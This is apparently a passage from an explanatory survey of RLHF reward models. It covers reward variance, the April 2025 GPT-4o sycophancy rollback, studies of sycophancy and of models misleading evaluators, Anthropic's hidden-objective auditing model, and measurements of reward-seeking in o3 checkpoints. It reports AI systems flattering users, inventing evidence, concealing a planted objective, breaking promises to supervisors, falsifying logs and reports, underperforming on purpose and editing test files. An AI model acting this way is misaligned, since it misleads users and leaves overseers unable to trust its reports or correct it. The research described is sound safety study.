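| Wide | 0, 2, −3 | 3 of 3 | 1.21 | 60% | 1.15 |
| Narrow | 0, 0.2, −0.3 | 3 of 3 | 0.012 | 40% | 0.74 |
| Flawed | 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 | 60% | 1.15 |

The wide and narrow models rank the responses identically, but the policy improves about ten times faster with the wide one. The flawed model improves the policy as much as the wide one over this step, because it misjudges a response that the policy rarely gives. With a KL penalty, the wide and narrow models also lead to different final policies. When β is 1, the exact solution gives the sound answer 82% of the time under the wide model and 43% under the narrow one.

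Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking. With four samples, both the wide and the narrow model select the sound answer 85% of the time. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results so much better than PPO results.

Multiplying the narrow model's scores by ten would fix the problem in this example. Rescaling helps less when a reward model compresses its scores on some prompts but not on others, because no single multiplier suits both groups. Real algorithms also estimate each update from a few sampled responses, so multiplying the scores amplifies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

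The best reward model also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B and almost never writes A.

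### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the policy's own responses and from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written. They built a sixth by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking intact. They put all the scores on a common overall scale before training the policy. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

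| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. At the start of training, the policy improved faster with one of the learned reward models than with the gold scores. This advantage was temporary, as the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with longer training against a learned reward model. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

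After the first stage of training, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so they make accuracy look like a worse predictor than it is. In three variations with a smaller policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41.

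In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies against four public reward models. For a Llama 3.2 1B policy they had fine-tuned themselves, the best reward model scored only 74.5 on the original RewardBench. For Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, the best was the one with the highest RewardBench score, 90.9. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance with both policies, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward. High variance speeds up optimisation whether or not the rewards are accurate.

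*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrong reward model score can have almost no effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce the response at the start and training is short enough. A wrong score below the policy's average reward is usually harmless too, because the policy moves away from that response anyway.

Some reward model errors even speed up learning. Suppose the three-response example also has an excellent answer worth 4, which the policy gives once in a thousand times. In the first step, the sound answer's weight rises about 150 times as much as the excellent one's, because the sound answer is so much more common, and the excellent answer's probability falls. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre response too low prevents this,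 although it makes the reward model less accurate.

### Length and formatting

A reward model can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If people prefer the longer response in 65% of labelled pairs, a reward model that only counted words would be right 65% of the time on held-out pairs, not far below InstructGPT's reward model. But a policy trained against the word-counting model could raise its reward by padding its answers.

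RM-Bench, another public benchmark, tests for this kind of bias by varying the length and style of responses to prompts from the original RewardBench. The three Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiment scored about 89% on RewardBench but 70% to 71% on RM-Bench. Style explains only part of that drop, because RM-Bench also makes the errors in its wrong responses subtler. High RM-Bench scores did not guarantee a good policy either, since those three models had the highest scores of the 17 and some of the worst PPO results.

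Lai and colleagues looked directly for correct choices made for wrong reasons in *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they choose a response. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its written reasoning is that a bulleted list is easier to read.

Two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, chose correctly in 88.5% and 87.9% of RewardBench 2 pairs. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's test results improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation did not give the real reason in 36.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

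Training a reward model only for correct choices can make it more likely to explain those choices wrongly. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a set of human preferences from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with a wrong explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only correct choices with sound explanations, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. The policy trained against the first reward model averaged 59.4 on eight tests and the policy trained against the second averaged 61.7, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

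Stronger models seem less prone to the problem. On RewardBench 2, the share of correct choices with a wrong explanation was 3.4% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 27.4% for a small Qwen model. These figures cover every kind of bad reason, not only length and formatting. They also depend on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote most of the reference explanations and graded the other explanations against them. In addition, a model's written explanation may not describe what drove its choice.

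Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a chat test that corrects for style. However, a higher RewardBench score did not reliably mean a better policy in these runs either.

### The wrong responses, or a separate property?

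One interpretation of these results is that accuracy matters but benchmarks measure it on the wrong responses. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from any fixed set of responses, and Anthropic's team had already found that reward models became less accurate as responses improved. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own responses tended to produce poor policies and overoptimisation.

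Results from better-matched benchmarks support this view. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained against 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are more closely linked to best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

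The other interpretation is that ease of optimisation is a separate property, which no test of accuracy can detect. The clearest evidence is the shrunken gold model, which ranks every possible response correctly yet still trains a policy slowly. But that model is artificial, and among the five learned reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so their results can't show which of the two affected training.

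The two interpretations overlap because accuracy measures only part of generalisation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the narrow model in the example predicts that judges will prefer the sound answer to the vague one 55% of the time, while the wide model predicts 88%. If judges actually prefer it 88% of the time, the narrow model has generalised badly even though its ranking is perfect, and its loss on held-out pairs would reveal the error. But if judges are nearly indifferent between the policy's likely responses, a reward model that matches their preferences exactly will also have low variance, and learning will be slow even though the reward model is correct.

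Adjusting accuracy for the policy has helped only a little so far. Shang and colleagues trained four policies against each of 13 reward models. Accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better when they ignored mistakes about responses that scored below the policy's average. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently. This counts somewhat against the first interpretation, although those responses came from a fixed dataset. Every version of accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative.

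## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Accuracy tests cannot show when the judges prefer the wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. OpenAI traced it partly to a new reward based on users' ratings.

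### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage for two days and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

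About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Bloomberg reported that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

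OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

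OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but a toy calculation shows how a small change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's combined score minus the flattering answer's is 1 − 3w, which is 0.1 when w is 0.3 and −0.2 when w is 0.4. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the honest answer by 2.7 when w is 0.3 and divides them by 7.4 when w is 0.4.

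### Why the tests passed

The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of prompts. The company's safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

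The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns. The new reward came from the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written rules.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let users opt in to an early trial, and announce even small updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

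Outsiders could observe the flattery and the rollback, but the explanation relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company called it an early assessment and did not report a training run without the new reward signal, which would have been the obvious test. Its two accounts also differ in emphasis. The first describes user ratings as a normal part of training and says the update focused too much on short-term feedback, while the second describes a new reward signal. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt as another possible cause, but OpenAI mentions a prompt change only as an emergency fix.

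The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first account thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second account is unusually detailed for a company's description of its own mistake, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check its diagnosis.

### Two faults with the same symptom

A policy can learn to flatter because the reward model generalises badly from good labels. For example, judges might reward encouragement for a beginner's first poem, and the reward model might then reward encouragement for someone about to spend their savings on a hopeless business. A policy can also learn to flatter because the judges themselves prefer flattery and the reward model predicts this preference correctly.

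Better generalisation corrects only the reward model's errors in predicting what the judges would choose. A larger reward model, more comparisons or an ensemble can reduce those errors. If the judges would choose the flattering answer, these improvements make the reward model favour it more reliably.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, separated the second fault from the first mathematically. They assumed unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences, which ruled out errors of generalisation. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that the judges prefer the agreeing one.

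Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it 10% of the time. All agreeing answers are equally good, as are all correcting ones. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, a perfect reward model scores agreeing answers log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than correcting ones. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees with the false belief for different judges and values of β.

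| Judges prefer the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 7% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% of the time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 20% | 46% | 87% |

The reward model predicts the judges perfectly in every cell. A modest bias in the labels becomes a large bias in the policy because optimisation favours whatever scores higher, even if the difference is small. The same process makes the policy more truthful when judges prefer the correction slightly more often than not.

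Real answers vary in quality, so the outcome is harder to predict. Judges may slightly prefer most answers that agree with the user but strongly reject a few outrageous ones, and those few can lower the average score for agreement. Light optimisation would then reduce sycophancy. Under heavy optimisation only the highest-scoring answers matter, so the policy could stop producing the outrageous answers but continue to produce subtle flattery.

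OpenAI did not publish how judges rated the flattering responses, so outsiders cannot tell which fault was responsible. The favourable trial with users suggests that people liked the flattering responses at first, in which case the labels were at least part of the problem. But the model may also have generalised a preference for warmth from ordinary conversations to ones where warmth was dangerous.

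### Agreeable wrong answers

Evidence that human judgements contribute to sycophancy predates the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These figures are dated, but the paper's investigation of the cause is still useful.

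"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

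The researchers then compared people with the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. To make the sycophantic answers convincing, the researchers prompted a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

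Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

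The 95% figure doesn't show which fault was responsible, because the crowdworkers never judged the bare corrections and might also have disliked a flat contradiction with no reasons. The 45% figure is better evidence of a fault in the labels, since people and the reward model erred in the same direction on the same kind of question. The set was small, and the researchers warned that a few of the "misconceptions" might be true.

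Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling from an ordinary model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning started, so earlier training must have contributed.

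The researchers obtained better scores without any new labels by putting a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected more truthful responses, so it evidently had some ability to distinguish truthful responses that its normal scores did not fully reflect.

### Evaluators who accept more mistakes

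A policy can also learn to make its mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and measured how well people could judge their outputs. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

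For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from a public chatbot site. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

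They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Correct judgements earned higher pay. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
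|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the models' answers more correct. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

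The programming result shows most clearly that the judgements themselves can be at fault, because the reward came from fixed tests and no reward model had to generalise. The two tests' verdicts correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The evaluators' judgements correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. A reward can therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still train a model to write wrong programs that people accept.

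Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes fooled people much less than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. This rules out a broken training procedure and suggests that the flawed rewards caused the damage. The models are small and now old, and the time limits were tight, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

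### What research in 2026 adds

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which a user proposed a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

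They concluded that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modelling. Their theory shows this is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Nobody asked human judges about the same 128 responses, so some of the bias may come from reward models that generalised badly.

They also suggested that labels may be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. The conjecture is untested, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and to Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged replies in their own conversations. The crowdworkers in the misconceptions experiment had not written the prompts, so that experiment may have understated the bias.

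As a remedy, they propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with judges who prefer agreement 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.41 points would cancel the bias exactly and keep the policy's agreement at its original 10%. Other researchers had already found that such a penalty reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. But the penalty requires a program that can detect unwarranted agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too.

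Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if a professor had suggested it. These models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every version with further training gave up correct answers more often.

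The models began giving in with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it increased at every stage. The details of a developer's training recipe therefore matter more than whether it includes preference training. The main tests covered only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that did not reason before answering.

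Two Stanford researchers retested 50 well-known behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared from the newer models, but sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown. The comparison does not show how much of the growth came from preference training.

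A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues in *Science* in March 2026 helps explain why users' ratings don't correct sycophancy. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that 11 models endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did, by 49 percentage points on Lee's reading of the figures. The researchers also had 2,405 people talk to an AI about a conflict. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. If they had given it a thumbs-up, they would have rewarded the flattery that misled them.

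Most studies of sycophancy do not measure people's reactions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised the field for this and pointed out that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or reasonably treating the objection as evidence. The *Science* experiment avoids part of this criticism because it measured the effect on people directly.

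### Approval as a guide to truth

People can often tell from a response alone whether it is helpful. They know what they asked for, whether they understand the explanation and whether the tone suits them. It is harder for them to tell whether the response is true, because that depends on facts outside it, and people usually ask because they don't know the answer. Training on their approval therefore rewards signs of truth, such as confidence, detail and agreement with what they already believe. Anthropic's reward model had probably learned some of these signs when it scored a fluent but wrong account of American elections above an honest admission of ignorance.

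Users can also misjudge how helpful an answer is, because advice can please them today and harm them later. But they normally notice when an answer is useless, whereas they may never find out that a convincing answer is false.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two responses cannot separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. The argument holds for more labels from the same judges, but it is too pessimistic about labels in general. The table of judges and β values shows that a fairly small improvement in the judges can reverse the outcome if it moves them across 50%.

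A majority vote helps only on questions that judges already tend to get right. With five independent judges, the majority is right 68% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Hard misconceptions need judges who know the subject or can look it up, and the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were not allowed to look things up.

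Tools help judges only when they use them on the right part of the problem. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, and they made fewer mistakes than the readers. But after the model was trained with RLHF, they still accepted nearly half of its wrong programs, because their tests were too simple to expose the errors.

An AI assistant could suggest harder tests, point out errors or argue the opposing case. Wen and colleagues list several studies of such help, but note that most did not test it on the subtle, misleading errors that RLHF tends to leave behind. An assistant trained on the same human approval might also miss the errors its users miss, so developers would need to check its advice against answers they know to be correct.

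## Models that learn what the grader rewards

In the cases so far, a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes through trial and error, without any information about the reward model. But language models also learn from text about RLHF and its weaknesses, so a capable policy could act on what it has learned about its *grader*, the process that scores its responses. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to show this adversarial effect.

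The difference matters most for rare errors. If a policy gives an overrated kind of response once in a million samples, a training run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including one. A policy that has learned from text that the grader rewards such responses could produce one on the first prompt that allows it.

### A planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model like this for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their experiment shows how such a model behaves and how hard it is to find out what it is doing. Because they planted the model's objective, the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

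In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model to predict synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes with chocolate, unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote.

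The next stage trained the model to use this information. The original experiment used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the replication used DPO. Another model scored each response by how many of the relevant biases it catered to, and DPO trained the policy to produce high-scoring responses rather than low-scoring ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues held back five biases by removing every training example in which one of them was relevant or appeared. DPO still made the model exploit those five more often. No training pair had rewarded them, so the model must have combined the information in the documents with a general tendency, learned from exploiting the other biases, to do what reward models score highly. This tendency carried over less well when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning alone.

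The last stage of training taught the model to hide that its odd habits came from reward model biases. One of the invented biases was an extremely low score for any response admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. The researchers had Claude question the model in many ways, then used DPO to favour answers that did not reveal the biases. Before this stage, the model would explain where its habits came from, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the biases.

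In the original experiment, four teams of people investigated the model. Having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaved strangely revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, and having it write the user's side of a conversation did so in 1.2%. Neither technique worked on the replication after its concealment training.

Looking inside the replicated model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the synthetic documents. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers weren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer.

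Objectives planted through documents may also be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours and found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 21 July 2026) looked for a similar tendency where nobody had deliberately introduced it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor watching a deployed model. The researchers measure reward-seeking by changing the model's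 beliefs about the grader and observing how much its behaviour changes. A "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed and acts on.

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to put the new information in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers on OpenAI's website, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

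The researchers picked this example for illustration, and it is hard to interpret. A model might treat the metadata as a second instruction, or infer that it is being tested and give the answer the testers seem to want. For their main measurements, Højmark and colleagues therefore left the prompt unchanged and trained the model on synthetic documents, as Anthropic had. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model responding to it, so the model had no example to copy.

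One set of documents is not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, then trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. If p is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it, and q is how often it appears when the other party does, the measure is

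gap = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))

A positive gap means that the model's output favours the grader over the other party, which was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained its abilities, before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The grader's lead over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

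The next experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
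| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents. Training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed that rate little, and most of the gap comes from the drop after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

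The trend calls for caution because it comes from one training run and was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The documents' contents also appeared more often in the reasoning of late checkpoints, and these mentions were nearly always about the grader. Better recall of the documents may therefore explain part of the trend, although the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient.

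Tests that stated the grader's preference in the prompt did not show the same rise. Højmark and colleagues concluded that those tests were unreliable because later checkpoints reason more about being tested. This is plausible, but they trusted the document method partly because it gave the order they expected. They had better evidence for the method from three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three tests, however, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

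The method also depends on how deeply the documents change a model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat for reward. If implanted beliefs are sometimes shallow, a small gap might mean only that the documents had little effect, though this explanation is less plausible for a large gap.

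### Seeking reward and exploiting a flaw

Exploiting a flaw, often called *reward hacking*, means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A model can do this without any belief about a grader. In a well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. A language model could likewise learn to mark every difficult software test to be skipped, just because doing so had been rewarded. The summariser that ended its posts with "pls" and "halp" probably had no information about its reward model either. A model can also flatter users from habit alone.

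A model can also seek reward without exploiting anything. If its grader reliably checks for honesty, the model can get a high score by being honest. Such a model behaves as the developers hoped, but would behave differently if it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how often both models chose the coding style the grader preferred, before and after that training. The average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood had separately judged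 that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly, which fits its larger increase, though the comparison covers only two models.

### Why a reward-seeking model can pass tests

A test distinguishes two kinds of model only if they behave differently on it. Suppose 20% of the models a developer might have trained are reward-seekers, which pass an honesty test 98% of the time because they recognise what it rewards. The other 80% value honesty for its own sake and pass 99% of the time. If the developer's model passes, the chance that it is a reward-seeker falls only from 20% to 19.8%.

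Training has the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning updates a policy based on the rewards its responses receive, so it can't favour an honest policy over a reward-seeking one that gives the same responses. When a reward-seeker misbehaves, penalising it may only correct its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The usual remedy for a bad habit is to train on a wider range of situations, but this works less well on a model that can infer what the grader rewards in each new situation.

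More accurate reward models would not remove the problem. Even if a reward model scored every training response perfectly, how the policy generalises would still determine what it does when it believes that nobody is scoring it or that the scorer is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, not only in the finished model.

### Other graders and finished models

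None of this evidence comes from a policy that learned reward-seeking in ordinary RLHF. Anthropic's model had a planted objective, and its reward model biases were fictional. The o3 study looked at coding, and its documents described an automatic code grader. Programming tasks often contain clear signs of what earns a reward, such as tests to pass, whereas people's preferences in conversation are harder to infer. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of rewards in conversation.

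The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the models people use. In a March 2026 OpenAI article, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3. They measured *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model can do this without seeking reward, for instance by noticing a grader and ignoring it.

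| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

After safety training, the model did much better on the first test, but metagaming hardly changed on the second, and both measures got worse on the third. The model may have improved on the first test because it learned to act well for good reasons, or because it learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

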